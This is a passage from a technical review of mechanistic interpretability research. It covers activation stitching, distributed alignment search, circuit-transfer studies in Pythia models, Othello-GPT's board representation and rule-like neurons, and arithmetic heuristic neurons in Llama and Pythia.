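Because the map is trained on the task, it can succeed between layers that hold different information. Suppose the first layer places sentences with "these" at (1, 0) and sentences with "this" at (0, 1). The second layer normally encodes noun endings, with plural sentences near p and singular ones near s. A map whose two columns are p and s moves every sentence to the right place, so the stitched network always chooses the correct verb, even though the first layer doesn't use noun endings. Any layer that puts each class in its own cluster could pass the same way,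 even if it came from a network trained for an unrelated purpose.

Good stitching accuracy therefore shows that the first layer separates the classes and that the second network can use this separation after the map translates the activations. The test is stricter if researchers fit the map to the second layer's activations instead of the task labels, or if they check outputs that depend on other information in the second layer, such as which noun the sentence contains.

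Stitching within one transformer also has the carry-forward problem described earlier for probes, because a map close to the identity may work even if the layers in between added nothing relevant.

### Learning which directions to swap

A swap of a component's whole activation moves everything in it, including information unrelated to the label. Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps only a subspace:

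h′ = h_target + V·Vᵀ(h_source − h_target)

The columns of V are unit vectors at right angles to one another. DAS uses gradient descent to find the columns that make the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The researcher has to choose the number of columns in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with its directions. The paper applied this method to the language model Alpaca on a simple numerical reasoning problem and found that the alignment still held when the inputs and instructions changed.

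In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS on the name task in GPT-2 small to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Around layer 8, at the last word, IIA was about 11% in the residual stream entering the layer, 48% in the attention output and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. The layer's attention heads therefore write most of this information.

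When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each head of that layer separately, every head had an IIA of 0%. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had already identified as carrying the signal, together scored below 20%. IIA kept rising as Wu and colleagues added the remaining heads. In layer 9, head 9 is the strongest name mover, but alone it scored 0% on the correct name, and up to 11 heads were needed to come close to the maximum.

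Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across heads, or that it emerges only when several heads act together. The heads could also hold duplicate copies of the information, since swapping one copy can't override the others. IIA also measures only whether the top answer changes, so small contributions that together change the answer can each score zero.

A graded measure avoids that cutoff. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report how much of the logit difference between the two names a swap removes:

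decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before)

When the logit difference decreases by 100%, the model has no preference, and beyond 100% it prefers the wrong name. If we treat the toy network's evidence as a logit difference, swapping one copy decreases it by 50% on every input. Swapping one heuristic decreases it by 200% on its own group and 0% on the others, which also averages 50%. This measure is more sensitive than IIA, but we still have to break the results down by input.

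### Activating a pathway the network does not use

Swapping activations in a learned subspace can change the output as predicted even when the network normally uses nothing in that subspace. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore copies x through the third unit alone. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

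Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, with x = 1 in the target and x = 5 in the source, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been replaced. This happens because the first unit varies with the input and the swap carries part of that variation into the second unit, which affects the output. The third unit, which does the copying, stays at 1 throughout.

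To look for this in practice, Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction in an MLP block's neurons into a null-space part, which the block's output matrix ignores, and a row-space part, which it reads. If the direction is genuine, swapping the row-space part alone should work about as well. Their main case was the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the name task. They compared it with a direction learned in the residual stream after that layer:

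| What they swapped | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

At least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's neuron space lie in the null space, so a learned direction can easily pick up variation that doesn't affect the network's output.

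Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the split would also rule out genuine directions. In the three-unit network, they calculate that swapping the row-space part of the third unit's direction produces only 20% of the direction's full effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead swap along the line it spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to unit length and gives an output of 5.

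The rescaled test still fails in this example because the misleading direction also produces 5. The output reads only one direction, so every row-space part lies along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one, so the comparison doesn't single out the genuine direction in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels for the three units are artificial, since a rotation of the hidden layer can exchange the roles. Separating out the row-space part is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output matrix reads up to 768 directions.

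The reply's objections to the experiments also have merit. Wu and colleagues see an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right, as a failure to find any structure. They add that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% decrease. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the first objection, noting that circuits often have several components sending the same signal, so three that each shifted the log-odds by half would together robustly change the prediction.

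The −8% is the most useful number in the table for studying redundancy. Swapping all the neurons transfers everything the MLP holds about the source sentence, yet it made the predicted change slightly less likely. The learned direction worked only when separated from the rest of the activation. A component with that pattern may be able to carry the signal, but this is no evidence that it normally does. Reporting both swaps makes the pattern visible. The fitted map in a substitution test could mislead in a similar way, and checking that M·w_A stays within the range of B's real writes would help guard against this.

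### Circuits that differ without computing anything different

Researchers often infer that different circuits implement different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this inference on a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The paper groups words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and adds a control condition that mixes the bands.

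The ACDC algorithm removes connections between components one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. Running it on three samples of each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits did differ between bands. In every model, Jaccard similarity (the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit) was higher for two circuits from the same band than for two from different bands, but the gap was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, the similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the search on new examples changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did.

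To see whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues defined a core of connections that appear in all five conditions. They then added the connections found only in band b and measured the boost in accuracy on each condition:

transfer efficiency(b) = (mean boost on the other conditions) / (boost on b)

A value of 1 means the added connections help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own.

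| Model | Boost on own condition | Boost on other conditions | Transfer efficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81.4% | 0.023 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 92.6% | 0.022 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96.4% | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94.4% | 0.028 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97.0% | 0.023 |

The supposedly specific connections are therefore mostly generic. The rise in efficiency with model size is less meaningful, since the difference is 0.023 in both the smallest and largest models. The ratio is higher in the largest model because its core works so badly alone that any completion improves performance substantially.

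That core recovers 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 13.7% in the largest. A looser core, which includes every connection found in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. The connections found in only one condition score 0% on their own, and only 1% to 2% of them reappear in all three samples.

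The small advantage on a circuit's own band was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it nearly vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. This evidence is not conclusive, because zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, where any difference would be hard to see. Under mean ablation, the differences in those models were larger, at 0.05 to 0.07.

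### Representations and interchange across word frequencies

Five further measures compared each circuit's activations with those of the full model. Median CKA between the two residual streams was at least 0.93, and the MLP neurons kept similar preferences, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 in the models above 70 million parameters. The geometry of the embeddings, the spread of attention and the amount of information about the band also changed little. These results show that cutting the model down to a circuit didn't distort its representations. The measures don't compare computations across bands, because each circuit is matched only against its own model.

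In their interchange test, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared bands by replacing the residual stream at the last position with the stream from an example in another band and checking whether the model produced that example's target word. In the four larger models, interchange intervention accuracy was at least 0.94 for all 20 ordered pairs of conditions and differed from same-band swaps by at most 0.004. The smallest model scored 0.466 for both cross-band and same-band swaps, about the same as its accuracy on the task without a swap.

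Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the target, so the result depends on where the swap occurs. However, the high scores come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was at or near the end of the network in most models. By then the stream may mainly encode the word to be produced, and a swap would transfer that word even if the two bands had computed it differently. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the bands share a format for the answer, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

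Boundless DAS located the information that distinguishes low-frequency from high-frequency words in 12 to 32 dimensions of the stream (0.6% to 6.3% of its width). The models' answers also settle later for rare words, a delay that Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain.

### A control with two genuine rules

A method that always reported one mechanism would have produced the same findings, so the researchers built a task with two mechanisms. The first token determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired only copying, and removing MLPs impaired only use of the table.

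On these six models, the same procedure clearly distinguished the rules. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.789 across samples and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when one runs through attention and the other through MLPs. Two heuristics in neighbouring heads would be harder to separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't claim that their method would find competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.

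They also repeated the main transfer tests, but not the interchange tests, on subject–verb agreement. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99. One of the five models, Pythia-410M, kept a significant advantage on its own band after correction for multiple tests, at 0.019. On the copying task, low-frequency circuits had been larger in the four larger models, but this pattern did not reappear on subject–verb agreement.

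On the copying task, the smallest advantage that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test could therefore miss a rule that mattered for one word in a hundred. ACDC kept or removed each connection at all positions together, so the study can't detect specialisation by position or among features inside one component.

### Applying the transfer test to redundant components

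The study compares circuits found on different inputs, whereas redundant components operate on the same inputs. Its most relevant evidence on redundancy comes from repeated circuit searches within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit did about as well on another sample's test data as on its own. Several different sets of connections are therefore each enough for the same task.

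This doesn't establish that the model contains independent copies. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The search may be unstable, it may be selecting one of several equally good small circuits, or the model may contain genuine parallel pathways. Their results support the first two, but they would have to ablate several circuits together to demonstrate the third.

How researchers cut the network also affects what looks redundant. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the core's components, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. Keeping a whole head preserves routes unrelated to the one under study.

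The transfer formula can be applied to redundant components by replacing frequency bands with groups of inputs. If the components in the toy network are copies, adding component 1 to components 3 and 4 raises accuracy by 12.5 points in every group, for a transfer efficiency of 1. If they are heuristics, it raises accuracy by 50 points in group 1 and not at all in the others, for an efficiency of 0. However, the researcher has to guess the right groups. If each chosen group contained an equal mixture of the four correct ones, heuristics would also have an efficiency of 1.

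### Heads that pass every test except transfer

Broad transfer is far from universal. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times. He separates four kinds of evidence that a head carries out a requested computation:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the behaviour.
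- **Decodability:** a probe can read the task from the head's output.
- **Ablation reversal:** restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a prompt that requests a different computation changes the answer accordingly.

Tests of transfer need controls because a swap also moves information about the source prompt's wording and answer. Quirke compares the swap with swaps from prompts that request the same computation as the target, swaps from prompts that have the same answer but request a different computation, and random changes of equal size. Quirke also requires the model's top answer to change, since a small shift in probability shows only that the swap had some effect.

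In Qwen2.5-7B, one head in the first layer looked like a good candidate for handling time arithmetic. Removing the top five heads for these prompts lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%.

Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt about adding time to one about subtracting time. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, but the increase was 1.338 when the source prompt requested the same computation as the target. The log-probability of implausible answers also rose, so the head was carrying general context from the source prompt, not an instruction to add.

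Quirke highlights eight cases in which restoring the prompt positions repaired most of the damage, but none showed a clean transfer. In three, including two from Mistral-7B, the control swaps had effects comparable to the main swap's. In the other five, the main swap had almost no effect or made the source's answer less likely. For example, restoring one head in Llama-3-8B repaired all of its damage on digit questions, but transferring its output changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

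Only about eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task received the full set of controls. Each kind of task had 25 items, and Quirke reports no complete confidence intervals for these transfers.

Quirke's positive controls are also narrower than the claim they support. In one, a vector that encodes a task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on prompts that left the task open, but it had no effect on prompts that explicitly requested the opposite. In the other, a swap in a small transformer trained to add and subtract did override the instruction, with a success rate of 0.94 against 0.33 for a random change. However, this worked in only one of three training runs, and the swap was in the residual stream, not a head. Neither control shows that the method would detect a head that could override an explicit instruction, and Quirke does not treat his failures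 as proof that no state could do so.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different swaps. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped a late residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier components, between prompts that follow the same rule, while Quirke swapped one to five heads between prompts that request different computations. Quirke's distinction between moving an answer and moving a computation also applies to the copying study, where the interchange test moved a target word.

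Redundancy could explain some of Quirke's failed swaps. If ten heads each carried the instruction to subtract, replacing one of them, or even the top five, might leave enough of the others to determine the answer. Adding heads to the swap one at a time, as Wu and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, would test this. If the heads hold copies of one representation, each added head should raise the logit for the source prompt's answer on the same prompts until the answer changes. If they apply different rules, each added head should change the answer on a different set of prompts.

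## The board representation in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Many of its neurons appear to apply separate local rules, but together they produce a single board representation that can be decoded from the model's activations. Whether those neurons count as redundant therefore depends on whether we compare the inputs that activate them, their output directions, or the resulting board representation.

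### The model and its task

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves without showing it a board or any rules. The model has eight layers (numbered 0 to 7) with eight heads each, a residual stream of width 512 and about 25 million parameters. The version that most later studies use was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that this version predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

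### From nonlinear probes to "mine, yours, empty"

Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Small nonlinear networks worked well as probes but linear ones did not, so the researchers concluded that the board representation was nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With the original labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%. A baseline that always guessed the most likely state of each square at each move reached 61.8%.

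A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour even when the residual stream contains both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m·t = +1, and a linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also labelled discs as mine or yours, because the rules for a legal move depend only on whose disc is whose.

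An accuracy of 99% is less impressive than it sounds because many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* uses as its floor the accuracy of assuming that no disc ever flips. A linear probe with an accuracy of 0.99 recovered 92% of the possible improvement over that floor. If the ceiling is 1, these rounded figures put the floor at very roughly 0.9. Most of the board can therefore be predicted without computing flips, but the probe also recovers nearly all of the rest.

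To check that the model uses this code, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe direction p to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + α·p

The edit could, for example, change one disc from "yours" to "mine". They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent, averaged 0.12 errors.

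The 192 directions (three states for each of 64 squares) also have structure in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the separate probes with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state:

score(square s, state c) = r_sᵀ · B(h) · f_c

A linear map computes the matrix B(h) from the residual stream h. The probe that uses B(h) reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Neighbouring squares tended to have similar vectors, so two components that write information about adjacent squares may have similar outputs without duplicating each other. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model builds the board this way.

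### Looking for a second copy of the board

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for a redundant board representation in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, removed the two directions that distinguish the square's three states, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They take this to confirm that the board representation is unique.

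The result is surprisingly clean, given that Jiang's refitted probes almost always recovered after he deleted one direction. The 33% accuracy is also odd, because a probe that always picked a square's most common state should usually do better. It matches the chance level for three equally common states, but a square's states are not equally common. Averaging the separate accuracies for the three states could explain the figure, as could a problem in retraining. The experiment is worth repeating with the most-common-state baseline for comparison.

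If the result holds, it is good evidence against a second linear copy of the board in other directions at that layer. As in the toy network, we can't tell from erasure how many components wrote the first copy or whether they wrote the same information.

### Neurons that detect local patterns

Singh and colleagues extended 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, whose best guess was that Othello-GPT relies on a collection of independent heuristics, each limited to a small part of the board, but who could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm.

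Part of Lin and colleagues' evidence concerns how the model picks legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make some move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. They treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is positive when its activation exceeds a threshold. They found 610 neurons that detected a set of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns, and lowering the required score to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

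Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7, removal raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. The effect in the earlier layers may be small either because another neuron detects the same pattern or because a different pattern makes the same move legal.

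Singh and colleagues automated the search by using a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activation from the state of every square, the last move and the squares it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Each tree translates into a list of conditions under which the neuron fires. For example, a neuron might fire when C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal (this paper numbers columns from 0).

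Their ablation has a matched control, which makes it more informative than removing neurons one at a time. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed the neurons that their trees assigned to one pattern, then measured the damage on positions with only that pattern and on positions with only the other.

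| Effect on the legal move | All squares, own pattern | All squares, other pattern | Outside the central 4 × 4, own pattern | Outside the central 4 × 4, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

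The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, as expected if they encode distinct heuristics. But the difference is modest on the average measures, with about two to three times as much damage to that pattern. The paper's abstract reports a 5- to 10-fold difference, which roughly matches only the measures that count near-total losses, and only on squares away from the centre. Even on a neuron group's own pattern, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms, which could be more neurons for the same pattern or a different kind of rule.

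They also replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas setting the same neurons to their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy.

### A set of flipping rules that failed

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tried to explain how the model decides which discs to flip, but got a negative result. He defined rules that each specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied.

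For each move, he kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set all others to their average activations. If the neurons implemented the rules, the probe should still have shown the right discs flipping. The probe did no better than when he replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where he had left many neurons unchanged.

Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only one set of rules, that his threshold could have been stricter, and that the code may contain a bug. His test is also harder to pass than Singh and colleagues'. They asked whether removing a pattern's neurons does selective damage, while Maar asked whether the chosen neurons are enough without the rest. The chosen neurons would not be enough if the model depends on many small contributions and corrections from the others.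 The studies also cover different steps, since Maar examined how the model updates the board and Singh and colleagues' ablation targeted the choice of legal moves. Together, they give more support to the claim that rule-like neurons detect legal moves than to the claim that single neurons fully explain flipping.

### One square, step by step

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the 2024 project, follows square C4 early in one game. A probe gives about equal probability to "mine" and "yours" after layer 0, then correctly classifies the square as "yours" after layer 1.

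Projecting the parts of the stream onto the "C4 is mine" direction shows where the change came from. The stream entering layer 1 contributes −0.07, the layer's attention heads +0.19 and its MLP −0.77, so the change comes from the MLP. Within the MLP, L1N421 (layer 1, neuron 421) accounts for about 37% of the change, and L1N1845 and L1N865 together account for another 30%.

L1N421 follows a simple rule. If the last move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This makes sense because a disc at A4 often captures discs in the column below it. Captured discs take the colour of the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" to the player who moves next.

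The rule is sometimes wrong, because A4 can capture discs along a row or diagonal instead. The neuron fired on A4 in 44 of 50 games and stayed inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty. The rule was right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games (84%). In the other seven, at least one of the squares should have read "mine", so the neuron pushed that square's reading the wrong way, and later parts of the network corrected it by layer 4.

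The two other neurons also push squares below A4 towards "yours". The case study does not identify their exact triggers, so they could be near-copies of L1N421 or could respond to different captures. For example, a neuron that responds to a different capture might fire when the last move was C6 and neither C5 nor C4 is empty, and push C5, C4 and C3 towards "yours". It would never fire on the same move as L1N421, but both could change C4.

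| What one compares | Result for the two neurons | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that activate them | No overlap | Distinct rules |
| Effect along C4's mine–yours axis | Same direction | Shared encoding |
| Complete output vectors | Cosine of 1/3 | Partly shared |
| C4 in the residual stream afterwards | "Yours" in either case | One board |

The cosine assumes that each neuron writes information about three squares with equal strength and that the squares' axes are orthogonal. The two neurons then share one of their three axes. This partial overlap is related to feature sharding, but a search that compares whole output vectors with a threshold of 0.70 would miss the pair. To detect it, the researcher has to project both outputs onto the shared square's axis.

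The row neuron is hypothetical, but some real neurons that detect legal moves are related in the same way. They detect different patterns but can raise the logit of the same move, and Singh and colleagues' ablation shows that their triggers differ.

Some neurons also share a trigger but differ in effect. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best detected whether the last move had flipped G2. Two of them mark G2 as yours, while the other two have different functions related to G2. Comparing only their triggers would suggest that all four are copies. The first two match in both trigger and effect, so they are among the best candidates for duplicates.

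### Rules and the state they write

Othello-GPT can use many local rules and still have a single board representation. Neurons in early layers respond to particular moves and write to the directions that represent the board, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 read combinations of those directions and promote moves. The board representation can remain consistent even if these rules are crude.

The architecture also favours local rules. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, but the model has only eight. It therefore has to combine evidence from many moves in parallel, so even an orderly algorithm could look like a large collection of small checks at the level of single neurons.

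The model may make some predictions without using the shared board representation. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves could increasingly be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits suffice late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the model's late-game moves as intended, so the model still uses it. The edits don't rule out a second route that bypasses the board, because they change every layer and may also alter the simpler circuits' inputs.

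Othello-GPT's behavior also depends on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version trained on real championship games, unlike the version trained on random games, sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. A readable board state therefore does not guarantee that a model treats identical boards the same way. Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games and found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. This rise would be consistent with rules that cover crowded boards less well, but they did not test that explanation.

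### Similarity between games and between models

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained the same architecture on pairs of games. One variant flips only the outermost two discs in a captured line, another deletes captured discs, and a third, Iago, keeps the rules but scrambles the tokens that stand for squares. They trained separate board probes for each game on the mixed models.

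| Paired with standard Othello | Cosine between probe directions | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outermost discs flip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| Captured discs disappear | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Scrambled tokens (Iago) | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

The aligned scores are well above the 0.68 or so that random directions reach after rotation. Random directions score that high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up 192 vectors. A single rotation fitted to activations from all layers gives stronger evidence for Iago. When this rotation was applied to held-out games at any layer except the last, the model continued a standard game with nearly perfect predictions of the corresponding Iago moves.

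For the two games with altered rules, editing one game's board with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even for the variant with a raw cosine of only 0.67. This is causal evidence that the model uses largely the same board code for both games.

Chawla and colleagues also found components that distinguish standard Othello from the outermost-discs variant. When a list of moves fits both games, the layer 4 MLP marks squares that differ between them, and one head in layer 5 passes the signal on (counting layers from 1). Removing that head lowered the model's internal signal of which game it was playing by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the layer, so the other heads don't duplicate its job.

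In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven separate language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard aligned pairs of models with Procrustes rotations and report that the learned board features were very similar.

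That similarity may overstate how closely the models' board representations match. The activations came from the final layer, which prepares the next move, so two models that predict the same legal moves could match there even if they tracked the board differently. The procedure also refits the rotation using the best-aligned pairs from the previous round, which favours agreement.

*MetaOthello* examines whether one network uses the same code for different games, and the seven-model study examines whether different networks learn similar features. Neither measures redundancy, which concerns different components of one network on the same input. A network could pass every one of these similarity tests whether it had exactly one component for each square or four copies of each.

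### Tests on redundant components

Existing experiments only partly test whether redundant components in Othello-GPT share one representation. Singh and colleagues erased the board from the full residual stream and removed groups of neurons with a matched control. Several studies applied board probes from the residual stream to the outputs or weights of single components, which shows what each component adds to the shared representation. No published study seems to have used joint probing, error overlap or substitution to compare two Othello-GPT components that appear to do the same job.

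The three neurons that changed the reading of C4 would be a good place to start, because the case study already lists the games in which L1N421 does not activate or is wrong.

| Test | If the three neurons are copies | If they apply different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Record when each one fires on A4 | The same 44 games, including the seven misfires | Different games |
| Train a probe for C4 on all three activations | Little gain over L1N421 alone | A gain where L1N421 is silent or wrong |
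| Remove each neuron and list the games in which C4 becomes less certain | Largely the same games | Largely different games |
| Remove the other two and multiply L1N421's write by 1.8 | C4's reading recovers in every game | It recovers only where L1N421 fires correctly |

Scaling L1N421's output by 1.8 makes it supply the 67% that the three neurons supplied together. All four tests need games in which C4 flips along rows and diagonals as well as along the column below A4. Direct transfer would add little for single neurons, because each neuron's output lies along one fixed direction that a researcher can read from its weights.

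Transfer would be more useful for attention heads. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads in the first layer attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Both groups help record that a square is no longer empty, but their content differs because each covers moves that the other ignores. Two heads in the same group could be copies, but Maar found that heads which carry disc colours forward from earlier moves tend to handle different regions of the board. If heads within a group also divide the board this way, each should improve a joint probe's accuracy on different squares, and swapping one head's write for another's should fail outside the region they share.

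## Arithmetic neurons: separate heuristics or parts of one number code

Language models do simple arithmetic with a small share of their neurons, and removing some of these neurons usually lowers accuracy without destroying it. One account treats the neurons as separate rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and another as parts of a single code for numbers, built from waves with different periods. Both accounts hold that different neurons carry different information about the answer, but they disagree on whether the neurons output it in a common format, as Othello-GPT's rule-like neurons do with information about the board.

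### How the neurons were found and labelled

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one activation at a time with its value on a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the answers to the two prompts changed. A few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks did most of the remaining computation. Llama3-8B could still answer correctly when the researchers mean-ablated all but about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer from layer 16 onward.

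The researchers then looked at which prompts activated each neuron and drew up a list of rule types. A rule can concern the range, remainder or digit pattern of an operand or the result. Other rules cover equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. To match a neuron to a rule that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most strongly and calculated

score = (prompts on both lists) / k

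For rules about the result, they first multiplied each activation by how much the neuron's output raises the correct answer's logit. A score of 0.6 counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator matched at least one rule.

The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. The rule "the first operand is even" covers half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5. The same neuron would score about 0.1 for "the result ends in 2".

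### Removing neurons by rule and by prompt

In their first ablation, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that matched one rule. On prompts that the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They say some accuracy remained because neurons miss some of the prompts their rule covers and each prompt depends on several rules.

In the second ablation, the researchers listed the rules that a prompt satisfies and zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons tied to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined.

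These results are good evidence that the neurons don't all carry the same answer on every prompt. If they did, it would make little difference which ones the researchers removed. The results don't rule out redundancy among neurons for the same rule, since twenty neurons for "ends in 2" could all fire on the same prompts. The result of the second comparison is also partly built into the method, because neurons tied to rules that a prompt doesn't satisfy are mostly inactive on it, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing.

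### Working through 17 + 25

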